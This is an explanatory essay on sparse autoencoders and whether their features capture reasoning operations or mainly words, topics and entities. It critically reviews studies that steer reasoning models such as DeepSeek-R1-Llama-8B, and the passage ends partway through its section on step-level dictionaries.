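# Do sparse autoencoder features capture reasoning operations, or mainly concepts and entities?

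## What a feature could stand for: a word, a topic, a behaviour or an operation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can name. Each part is called a feature. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's outputs by examining its internal workings, and its best-known results are features for places, people and subjects. Researchers have since applied it to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, and have reported features for reflection, uncertainty and backtracking. Critics object that these features may track words that often accompany reasoning, such as "wait", or the subject matter of the problem. Settling the dispute requires knowing what a feature is and what it would take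 for one to stand for a step of reasoning.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. A token's list after a given layer is called an activation. It is a vector with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

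In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it rather than replacing it. The residual stream is the running total of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Both attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) add to it. Attention heads move information between positions, so the vector at a later word can contain material from an earlier one, while MLPs work on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, which matters here because many SAEs are used to describe the residual stream.

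Individual entries of an activation vector mean little on their own. Even in an MLP, where single neurons look like natural units, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space. The directions overlap, but this causes little interference because few features are active at once. This explanation assumes that a concept's presence corresponds to a fixed direction, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats as a useful approximation that holds only in some settings.

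### How an SAE learns its dictionary

If superposition holds, the task is to find a large set of directions such that a few of them, added together, rebuild any given activation. An SAE learns to do this in two steps. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into one number per feature:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and a learned offset for feature $i$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A feature "fires" when its number is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that fired, where $d_i$ is the direction belonging to feature $i$ and $b$ is a fixed offset:

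$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these to lower a loss with two terms, the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used essentially this loss in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They fixed the length of the directions so that the network could not reduce the penalty by shrinking the numbers and lengthening the directions. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a high value of the weight $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse, while with no penalty the network can rebuild its input without separating anything.

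A toy example shows the effect of the penalty. The activation is (3, 4), and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The offset $b$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

| Activity of the three features | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | (6, 8) | 25 | 1.2 | 26.2 |
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

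Two of the three descriptions are perfect, and the penalty favours the one that uses a single entry. The penalty also makes training settle on values that are slightly too small, because lowering the third feature from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty. Their TopK rule keeps only the $k$ largest feature values at each token and sets the rest to zero. In the toy case, encoder weights equal to the three directions give raw scores of 3, 4 and 5, and TopK with $k = 1$ keeps the 5.

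The loss only compares the activation with its reconstruction. It has no term for how the model produced the activation or how later layers use it. Bricken and colleagues considered this an advantage, because a feature's downstream effects could then serve as an independent check on its interpretation. The drawback for studying reasoning is that the dictionary can capture an operation only through the recurring trace it leaves in the activations. Some critics also argue that training on single tokens biases the dictionary towards words and topics.

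### Why the first showpieces were mostly things

Sparse autoencoders descend from sparse dictionary learning, which Olshausen and Field described in 1997. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to small open models, and Bricken and colleagues used it to decompose the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle-layer residual stream of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-feature dictionary on OpenAI's GPT-4.

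Anthropic's announcement of the Claude work highlighted features for San Francisco, Rosalind Franklin, lithium, immunology and function calls. Such a list partly reflects how researchers chose their examples. Bricken and colleagues studied features for contexts such as Arabic script and DNA sequences because checking for a set of characters is a simple way to test whether the context is present, and they said they had picked features that were easy to analyse. Templeton and colleagues also chose their opening examples, including the Golden Gate Bridge, because they were straightforward to interpret.

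*Scaling Monosemanticity* also compares chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and finds that names common in the training text usually have a feature, while rare ones usually do not. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. A famous bridge is therefore a nearly ideal candidate for a feature to showcase, because people mention it often and in similar contexts, and anyone can check the label. The same dictionaries also contained features for sadness, inner conflict, bugs in computer code and particular positions in a list, whatever the list contained. The best-known examples are therefore poor evidence of what proportion of a dictionary's features represent things.

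### Five readings of one passage

A model might write, "The train covers 180 km in 3 hours, so 50 km/h. Wait, 180 divided by 3 is 60." If one feature fires strongly near the start of the second sentence, it could stand for any of five things.

The entity is the train. Attention can carry information about it forward, so an entity feature may well fire some distance after the word itself. The topic is travel arithmetic, which covers the distances, times and speeds throughout the passage. The cue word is "wait", which also appears in sentences about waiting for a bus. The reasoning behaviour is self-correction, which here means going back to a stated result and replacing it. The operation is dividing 180 by 3 to get 60, a result that neither number gives alone.

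Most readers will easily tell the first three apart. Self-correction and division are easier to confuse because here they occupy the same few words, but other passages can contain one without the other. A writer who fixes a misspelt name is correcting herself without doing any division. If a model writes "so 60 km/h" at the first attempt, it has presumably divided, but there was no earlier answer to correct.

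Different operations can also produce the same behaviour. The model may have divided 180 by 3 afresh, retrieved "180 divided by 3 is 60" as a memorised fact, or copied the 60 from an earlier line of its reasoning, and the transcript would look identical in all three cases. The model could also arrive at 60 while it is still processing "50 km/h", in which case "Wait" would follow from a comparison of 50 with 60 that doesn't appear in the text. Self-correction is easy to label in a transcript, so researchers can gather thousands of examples and search for features that fire on them. But they have to infer division inside the model from how the output depends on the inputs, because the transcript doesn't show it.

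### States and maps

More fundamentally, an operation is an awkward target for an SAE because a feature's activity is computed from one activation vector. It therefore describes a state, while an operation maps one state to another. Division, for example, maps 180 and 3 to 60, and 150 and 3 to 50. A single state is not enough to identify the operation, since a vector that encodes 60 is consistent with dividing 180 by 3, multiplying 20 by 3, or recalling the answer.

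The map is in the model's weights. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) describe activations as representing information, and weights as reading it, transforming it and writing new information. They point out that finding a feature does not reveal which weights create, use or transform it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, and so are underdetermined as mechanisms. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Circuit research instead examines how components combine to carry out a computation, sometimes using transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input.

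*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise (2026)* lists four objects that researchers call features: single neurons, directions, dictionary elements and circuit components. Evidence about a circuit component may not apply to a dictionary element, even though both are called features. From here on, "feature" always means a dictionary element.

A state can still relate to an operation in several ways. A feature may mark that division is under way, in which case it should fire similarly for 180 ÷ 3 and 84 ÷ 7 and stay inactive for 84 + 7. It may represent an input or a result. A feature that represents the result should respond to 60 whether the 60 came from a division or from 20 × 3. Or it may help carry out the operation, in which case changing the feature should change the answer as the arithmetic predicts.

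In an experiment in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a feature for an entity, California, evidently served as an intermediate result. The researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They then switched off each active feature in turn and measured how far the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five features with the largest effects were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the question was instead about the main rival of Bryant's team, the features for California and Los Angeles mattered little. The researchers conceded that the example was somewhat cherry-picked. It also leaves open how the model's weights produce the steps from Los Angeles to California and from California to Sacramento.

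The early feature closest to an operation concerns addition. It fired on the name of a function in code when the function added its inputs, but not when it multiplied them. It also fired when the function only called another function that added. The researchers set the feature to five times its maximum activity while Claude 3 Sonnet processed code that multiplied 1 by 2. The model output 3 and described the function as returning a sum.

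This is good evidence that the feature influences which operation the model applies and does much more than respond to the word "add". But it does not show that the feature performs addition. A simpler reading is that the feature carries the information "this function adds", which later layers use. The addition itself would then happen in weights that the experiment did not examine.

### Labelling, ablation and steering

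Three methods supply most of the evidence about what a feature tracks. Automatic labelling is the cheapest. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model reads samples of text on which a feature fires and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other text, and the correlation between prediction and fact is the label's score. For the first five features of one dictionary, the labels and scores were:

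| Automatic label | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, with some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

Five features are too few to generalise from, but the order is suggestive, since the labels about characters predicted best and the only label about actions did worse than chance. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" scored highly because it covered the cases where the feature fires, and the scoring method took little off for the many other cases it covered. A label such as "reflection" could score well for the same reason. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises a related worry about names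 drawn from the strongest examples, because the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active.

Ablation means setting a feature to zero while the model runs and recording what changes. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that fired on apostrophes, the prediction that fell most was "s", the letter one would expect after "let'". Ablation finds the features that affect the output, which may not be the most active ones. In the Sacramento example, the California feature ranked only 97th by activation strength.

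In steering, by contrast, researchers add a feature's direction to the model's activations, or force ("clamp") the feature to a chosen value, and watch the output. When Anthropic clamped Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic used the same feature for its public demonstration, Golden Gate Claude.

The work on a code-error feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows that these methods establish much more in combination. The researchers first saw the feature fire on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in Python code. It fired on the same misspelling in two other programming languages but not in ordinary English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero, where nothing was misspelt. The researchers then changed the feature's activation. Strengthening it on correct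 code made the model produce an error message, and setting it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model give the output the code would have produced without the bug. Each edit to the input ruled out a rival explanation, which a list of strongly activating examples could not have done.

### What would support each reading

The same procedure applies to the train passage. Under each reading, some edits should leave the feature active, others should turn it off, and strengthening the feature should have a characteristic effect.

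| Reading | Should still fire | Should fall silent | Strengthening it should produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: train | New numbers; no correction | A cyclist replaces the train | More mentions of trains |
| Topic: travel arithmetic | A cyclist covers the 180 km | 180 sweets shared among 3 children | More distances, times and speeds |
| Cue word: "wait" | "Wait for the next bus" | "No, 180 divided by 3 is 60" | More uses of "wait", with or without a correction |
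| Behaviour: self-correction | "No, 180 divided by 3 is 60"; a corrected spelling | "So 60 km/h" at the first attempt | More returns to earlier steps, in varied wording |
| Operation: division | The sweets; "so 60 km/h" at the first attempt | "180 km plus 3 km is 183 km" | Division where the problem calls for something else |

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used edits of this kind in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning, searched for other non-reasoning text that would activate a feature, and paraphrased reasoning text to see whether the feature stopped activating.

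Steering results need particular caution because a model's output becomes part of its input. If strengthening a feature only makes "Wait" a more likely next word, the model will write "Wait" and may then continue with a correction, as text usually does after that word. The steered text would contain more self-correction even though the feature tracked only the word. A fair test would compare the steered model with an unsteered one that has "Wait" inserted into its text, or would block the word during steering. If the extra self-correction remains, that is good evidence that the feature stands for the behaviour.

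Testing whether a feature stands for an operation requires an even more exact prediction. Almost any large enough disruption to a model can spoil its answer, so a wrong answer after ablation is weak evidence about division. The evidence would be much stronger if an intervention changed the answer from 60 to 540, the product of 180 and 3, or if changing the dividend held in a feature from 180 to 150 produced 50.

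A feature that holds the result should also be able to hold a wrong result. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability (2025)*, paraphrasing an account by Harding, gives three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property: the activation correlates with the property, the model uses that information, and the activation can misrepresent the property. In the passage, the model first answered 50 when the true speed was 60, so a feature that represents the speed the model has worked out should encode 50 at that point.

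If a feature stops firing when a sentence is paraphrased, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the feature detects only wording, because another feature may fire instead. Bricken and colleagues found that their main Arabic-script feature failed to fire on the prefix "al-", and that another feature specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. A dictionary might likewise split self-correction between one feature for sentences that begin with "Wait" and another for sentences that begin with "No". Testing only the first would make it look like a word detector. A critic therefore has to check whether another feature fires when the wording changes, and a defender of reasoning features has to show that these features have more in common than firing near familiar phrases.

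## Features chosen by reasoning words in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, ran one of the first searches for reasoning features in an SAE. They started from words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which are far more common in reasoning models' output than in textbooks, and hypothesised that these words coincide with moments of reasoning inside the model. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning text from the much larger R1. From a dictionary of 65,536 features, they picked about 200 that were especially active around ten such words. They judged by hand that 46 of these track uncertainty, exploration or reflection, then steered the model with some of the 46 to see whether it solved more problems.

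Any feature that passes such a filter will have some connection with the ten words. Evidence that it represents more than those words has to come from the other parts of the study: the context window in the scoring formula, the manual inspection and the steering.

### Ten words for thinking aloud

The researchers took their reasoning words from OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of maths, science, coding and puzzle problems with reasoning traces by R1. They compared R1's traces with formal step-by-step solutions to the same problems and ranked words by how much more often they occurred in the traces. They removed top-ranked words that are very common in Google Books and chose the final list by hand, partly using research into how people talk when they explore ideas together.

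In an extended version under the same title, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) list the resulting words: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They kept "but" although it exceeded their frequency limit, because earlier research connects it with reasoning. "But" and "another" count only when capitalized, since the lower-case forms mostly occur outside reasoning.

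This way of choosing words affects what the features can show, because it favours behaviours like self-correction over operations like division. Both sets of text solve the same problems. A formal solution to a speed problem divides distance by time just as R1's trace does, so words that accompany division have little reason to be more frequent in the trace. Subtracting the frequencies leaves words for what R1 writes and a textbook omits, such as hesitating, proposing alternatives and going back. Of the ten words, only "therefore" normally introduces a conclusion.

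### How the ReasonScore works

The researchers call their selection formula the ReasonScore. It compares a feature's share of the dictionary's activity near the ten words with its share everywhere else. If $\mu_i(D)$ is the average activity of feature $i$ over a set of tokens $D$, the feature's share is

$$a_i(D) = \frac{\mu_i(D)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D)}$$

The set $D_R$ contains the tokens in a window around each vocabulary word, from two tokens before it to three after it. The set $D_{\neg R}$ contains all other tokens. The score is then

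$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = a_i(D_R)\, H_i^{\,0.7} - a_i(D_{\neg R})$$

The factor $H_i$ is an entropy, a measure of how evenly the feature's activity spreads over the ten words. If $p_i(r)$ is the proportion that falls in windows around the word $r$,

$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r} p_i(r)\log p_i(r)$$

This equals 1 when all ten words have equal proportions and 0 when one word has everything. Suppose that a feature accounts for 0.4% of all activity inside the windows and 0.1% outside them. Its score depends heavily on the spread:

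| Spread of the feature's activity | $H_i$ | ReasonScore |
|---|---|---|
| Even over all ten words | 1 | 0.30% |
| Even over two words | 0.30 | 0.07% |
| All on one word | 0 | −0.10% |

The entropy factor guards against the simplest cue-word explanation, because a feature that responds only to "wait" should score badly. This safeguard is weaker than it appears from the table, because the words often occur together. In "Wait, maybe", each word lies inside the other's window, so the activity of a feature that fires only on "wait" also counts toward "maybe". The penalty also doesn't screen out a feature that responds to a group of related sentence openers.

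Galichin and colleagues added the window because they expected a reasoning feature to be active as the model approaches a reasoning word and continues past it. The window lets in features that fire on the line break before "Wait" or on the check that follows. But the formula treats all positions inside the window alike, so a feature that fires only on the words themselves can still score well. They acknowledge that the window size and the exponent need further testing, and that ten words may not capture every pattern of reasoning.

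### From 200 candidates to 46 features

The SAE reads the output of layer 19, about 60% of the way through the model. The researchers trained it on a billion tokens, half from chatbot conversations and half from R1's reasoning traces. They computed the ReasonScore on 10 million tokens of OpenThoughts and kept the top 200 features, or 0.3%. The scores keep falling smoothly past this cut-off, and the researchers chose it partly because 200 features are few enough for people to inspect.

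A candidate feature passed the inspection if the relevant concept was reliably present when the feature was active, if it fired across varied reasoning tasks, and if it raised or lowered the probability of next words in an interpretable way that fits reasoning. Forty-six of the 200 candidates passed. The researchers say that some of the other 154 may also contribute to reasoning, but that their activity was too ambiguous to classify.

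The published examples vary more than a list of cue words would. One uncertainty feature fires on "But I'm not confident", "But I'm really not sure" and "But I'm not certain". Another fires on "But this is unclear", "But this is speculative" and "But this is just a guess". The examples for these two features share no single word for doubt, which is some evidence that the features capture a broader notion of it. One reflection feature fires where the model is about to check its work, as in "let me double-check" and "let me try another way to solve", and another fires where the model returns to the question, as in "But the problem states" and "But the question says". Nearly every example also contains "but", "wait", "maybe" or "let me", which is expected because the features were chosen using reasoning words.

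The inspection could not show whether the features respond to doubt or to its usual phrasing. The researchers drew the examples from OpenThoughts, which consists of problem-solving, so they had little chance of seeing whether the same feature fires on "Wait for the next bus" or "But I'm not sure she likes jazz". They also looked only at where features fire in existing text, and did not edit that text to remove the phrasing while keeping the doubt. Ma and Liang later ran their word-insertion test on features from the same SAE.

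An automatic labelling step gave a second opinion. The researchers strengthened and weakened each feature, showed the resulting answers to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked it to describe the feature's function and to group similar features. Only 5 of the 46 ended up in a leftover group. The groups sound more like reasoning than the hand labels do: they include self-correction, numerical accuracy, and the handling of edge cases. But they also differ from the hand labels for individual features:

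| Feature | Label by hand | Group from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 61104 | Uncertainty | Semantic elaboration and conceptual depth |
| 25953 | Exploration | Self-correction and backtracking |
| 46691 | Reflection | Edge cases and constraints |
| 4395 | Reflection | Reasoning depth and thoroughness |

Some of these pairs are compatible, since a model that reflects more may well go into more depth. The pair for feature 61104 is harder to reconcile because hesitation and elaborate explanation are different things, and this feature has the largest reported gain. Galichin and colleagues also note that features often affected tone and structure as well as reasoning.

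### What happened when the researchers strengthened the features

For steering, the researchers added a feature's direction $d_i$ to the activation at layer 19 throughout the response:

$$x' = x + \gamma f_i^{\max} d_i$$

Here $f_i^{\max}$ is the feature's highest observed activity, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. After trying strengths from 1 to 8 with ten features, they chose 2.

The researchers first screened all 46 features on MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least 0.5%, 29 left it unchanged or lowered it by at most 2%, and the remaining 8 lowered it by up to 4%. Most features that passed the inspection therefore did not improve accuracy. They kept the nine that did, along with feature 3942, which shortened responses considerably with little loss of accuracy.

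They ran these ten on MATH-500 again and on two further benchmarks: AIME 2024, which consists of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The model answered each question four times and the majority answer counted. The published table covers seven of the ten features:

| Feature | Accuracy: AIME 2024 | Accuracy: MATH-500 | Accuracy: GPQA Diamond | Thousand tokens: AIME 2024 | Thousand tokens: MATH-500 | Thousand tokens: GPQA Diamond |
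|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12.4 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12.0 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 14.0 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| 25953 | 60.0% | 94.2% | 53.0% | 12.8 | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14.7 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| 46691 | 56.7% | 94.2% | 54.0% | 14.0 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14.1 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
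| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11.1 | 3.4 | 6.7 |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that strengthening certain features makes the model think longer and is associated with better results. Five of the seven rows fit this pattern on all three benchmarks. Strengthening feature 61104 produces slightly shorter traces than the unsteered model on all three, so its gain on AIME cannot come from longer thinking.

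The study's headline figures obscure this because they combine the best results of different features. The abstract pairs an accuracy gain of 2.2 percentage points with traces that are 20.5% longer. On MATH-500, strengthening feature 4395 produced that accuracy gain but lengthened traces by only about 5%, while strengthening feature 16778 produced the 20.5% increase in length and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. *Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models*, a summary by Khamadeev and Galichin (2025) for their institute, also presents longer reasoning and higher accuracy as a joint effect of strengthening the features.

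### How large the gains are

Steering with feature 61104 raised accuracy on the 30 AIME problems from 53.3% to 66.7%, or from 16 correct answers to 20. Chance could explain this gain, even if steering fixed four problems and broke none, which is the hardest case to attribute to chance. If each changed answer were equally likely to improve or worsen, all four would improve one time in sixteen. This was also the best result among ten features, and the best of several results is more likely to look large by chance. The other gains on AIME were one or two problems.

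The gains on MATH-500 involve more problems. With feature 4395, the model answered 11 more correctly, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the researchers had selected this feature for doing well on the same 500 problems. At accuracies above 90%, scores on that many problems vary randomly by about one percentage point, so some features with no real effect would pass a threshold of 0.5%. Repeating the test on the same problems cannot fully correct for that.

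AIME and GPQA Diamond were not used in the screening, so they are the fairer test. Steering every feature in the table except 3942 improved results on both, which supports the researchers' claim. This is weaker evidence than six independent successes would be, because all six comparisons use the same unsteered run, and an unusually poor result in that run would make every feature look good.

There is some reason to suspect this on GPQA Diamond, where the unsteered model's reported score fell by as much as the largest steering gain. In the first version of their study, from March 2025, Galichin and colleagues reported 54.0% for the unsteered model with one answer per question. The later table gives it 50.0% with a majority vote over four answers, which should normally do at least as well, and gives 54.0% for the best steered features. Different sampling may explain the drop.

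The table also has no row for a random feature or a random direction of the same size. Without such a comparison, even a solid gain would show only that pushing the model in this direction helps, not whether the feature's link to reasoning words matters.

### What the steering can show about reasoning

Even if the gains are real, they don't show whether a feature represents cue words or self-correction. The benchmark table reports only accuracy and length, and both could rise in either case.

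In the sample transcripts, both models are asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry". The unsteered model lists the letters and answers three. The steered model counts the letters repeatedly, switches between two and three, and also answers three in the end. Much of the added text opens with "Wait" or "Let me" and contributes nothing to the answer.

Another transcript shows a useful correction. The problem is to find the number by which to multiply 10 in order to divide it by 2/3. The unsteered model answers 15, the result of the division. The steered model also gets 15, but then writes "But wait", goes back to the question, and gives the requested multiplier, 3/2. The same correction could have followed if the feature only made "But wait" more likely. The pair is also a single chosen example, and an unsteered model might have found the right answer on another attempt.

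None of these results is evidence about whether the features capture reasoning operations in the strict sense. The researchers did not try to change a particular intermediate result and predict the new answer, which would be a way to show that a feature takes part in a division, for example. They labelled the features as uncertainty, exploration and reflection, which are behaviours a reader can see in the text. The claim that such features are "responsible for the reasoning mechanisms of the model" goes well beyond this evidence.

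### The defence: banning the ten words

Galichin and colleagues anticipated the objection that the ten words in their vocabulary might be superficial markers. Besides checking whether the features exist before reasoning training, they prevented the model from writing any of the ten words while it was thinking. They compared this with ten runs in which they banned ten randomly drawn words instead.

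| Condition | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Reasoning words banned | 20.0% | 86.6% | 41.9% |
| Random words banned (average) | 48.6% | 89.4% | 48.5% |

Without the ten words, the model solved 6 of the 30 AIME problems instead of 16, and its traces on the three benchmarks were about 27% to 36% shorter. This effect is much larger than any in the steering table and is good evidence that the words affect the model's performance. A model that cannot write "Wait" or "Alternatively" loses its usual way of starting a check or a new approach.

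However, this result can also count against the features, because the ban applied to words and left the features unchanged. If writing "wait" leads the model to check its work, a feature that only promotes "wait" could also lengthen traces and raise accuracy. Evidence that the words matter therefore makes a steering gain weaker evidence that a feature represents anything beyond them.

The random bans also give a rough idea of how much scores vary. They lowered MATH-500 scores by 3.8 points on average, and the researchers describe the differences from the baseline as not statistically significant. The largest steering gain on the same benchmark is 2.2 points. This is another reason to treat the smaller gains with caution, though the comparison is loose, partly because the two tables list identical baseline scores but different scoring methods.

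In the extended version, the researchers also trained SAEs on five other layers and looked for features with similar activity. In layer 15, they found close matches for 39.5% of the 200 candidates, compared with 24% of randomly chosen features. The candidates also had a higher match rate in the other four layers. The researchers found comparable features in a model from Nvidia's Nemotron family, whose strongest examples included "Wait, perhaps" and "But how to". The features are therefore not specific to one SAE, but features for common phrases could recur across layers and models just as well.

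### Choosing features by the words they produce

In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected features by their effect on output words, which is a different property from being active near those words. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the last layer of the same DeepSeek model and of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. For each of five strategies, including backtracking and verification by another method, they collected typical keywords. They then multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that turns activations into scores for the next token. A feature remained a candidate if at least two of the ten tokens it promoted most were keywords for the strategy.

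That left 143 features for the DeepSeek model. Fang and colleagues steered with each candidate on a small set of problems, and GPT-4o judged whether the steered continuation showed the strategy more explicitly than the normal one. They found that 61% of the candidates could control a strategy, compared with 33% when they used the ReasonScore to pick the same number of features from their dictionary. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 52% and 27%. By this measure, about two thirds of the features most active around reasoning words in the DeepSeek model do not reliably produce the corresponding behaviour.

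The comparison favors selection by output, because a feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the output. Galichin and colleagues worked in layer 19, where many later layers can still transform a feature's effect.

Fang and colleagues also ran a control that the ReasonScore study lacks. They raised the scores of the keywords directly, without changing any feature. Averaged over both models and all five strategies, this produced the intended strategy in 41% of AIME cases, compared with 76% for steering with the best feature. In one example, boosting keywords made the model write "another", but it only tried another value in the same calculation. When steered with the feature, it began to look for a different approach. The researchers infer that their features encode strategies rather than just promoting keywords.

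Based on these results, a short keyword list cannot account for the effect, but the conclusion about strategies needs more caution because of where the intervention takes place. If the SAE reads the output of the last layer, as the description suggests, no later layer can use the added direction, so it can only shift next-token scores across the vocabulary. Any effect on later reasoning must then come through the words the model writes. The feature may therefore be a better-tuned word list, with suitable weights for thousands of tokens instead of a handful. On Qwen3-8B, steering also worked well at a range of layers beyond the twentieth, where this argument does not apply, but the main comparison with keyword boosting used the last layer.

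In another experiment, Fang and colleagues came close to the fair test of comparing a steered model with one that has "wait" inserted into its text. They added "wait" to the end of the reasoning that had led to wrong answers and let the model continue. The DeepSeek model corrected 21% of its errors on MATH-500 this way, and 33% when they also steered the continuation, using a trained selector to choose a strategy for each problem. On GPQA, adding steering raised the rate from 6% to 12%. One added "wait" therefore does not explain the whole benefit, but the steering continued at every token, so it could have kept adding other cue words.

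Smaller projects have matched features to reasoning words with fewer checks. *Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns?* is an exploratory study of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 32 school maths problems. It found three features in layer 10 that fired strongly on tokens typical of the model's thinking, and one of them was among the top features for 28 of the 32 problems. But the model opened many of its responses with the same "hmm", "okay" and "alright", so a feature for those words would also have recurred across problems. The author calls the findings preliminary and ran no formal statistical tests.

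### A similar gain without reasoning words

We can learn little about reasoning words from the accuracy gain if features chosen in an entirely different way improve accuracy about as much. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide such a comparison in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, also using DeepSeek's Llama-based model. They had GPT-4.1 write up the solution to each of 100 maths problems twice, once in words and once in symbols. They averaged each feature's activity over each version and favoured features with a large difference between the two averages. The subtraction was meant to remove noise such as features for commas, which are equally active in both versions, but it would also tend to remove a feature for an operation that both versions share.

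Steering with features from this list raised the model's accuracy from 82.67% to 85.67% on a 300-problem sample of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 78.6% to 83.4% on another maths benchmark. Li and colleagues used the GSM8K sample to look for good features and settings, so the nine-problem gain there probably includes some luck. One feature they recommend for steering is described as "numeric expressions and mathematical components", which is a label for a topic or a kind of notation and does not suggest reflection or doubt.

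Li and colleagues then computed steering directions without using the SAE, from the differences between the model's activations on the verbal and the symbolic solutions. On the same model, steering with these directions was as accurate as steering with the SAE features on GSM8K, more accurate on two other benchmarks, and 0.4 points less accurate on the fourth. Steering can thus improve accuracy with features for mathematical notation, or without any SAE features.

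## Dictionaries trained on whole reasoning steps

A reasoning behaviour usually takes up at least a sentence, but an SAE that reconstructs the activation at every token treats each word separately. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced RISE, a method that trains an SAE on one activation per reasoning step. The training needs no list of reasoning words. They argue that the same word can play different roles in different contexts, and that people cannot list in advance every behaviour a model might have. They identified directions for reflection, backtracking and confidence in the resulting dictionary, and changed how often a model reflects by adjusting them.

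### One activation per step

The researchers worked mainly with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning text from R1. They had it answer 500 competition problems from the MATH training set and split each response at the line breaks between steps. They ran the question and response through the model again and saved the activation at each line break to represent the step that had just ended. They gave the SAE only 2,048 features because they expected reasoning behaviours to be much simpler than language as a whole.

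RISE took the idea of using line breaks from *SEAL*, an earlier steering method. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that the activation at a line break contains the information of the whole step and also determines the first token of the next one. These two roles make a feature harder to interpret. A feature that fires at the line break after "so 50 km/h" could record that the model has just stated a result or help produce "Wait" as the next word, and the training loss does not separate the two.

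Strictly speaking, RISE's SAE is still a token-level SAE, trained only on activations at line breaks. Unlike SAEs trained on whole passages, it does not average activations over a step.

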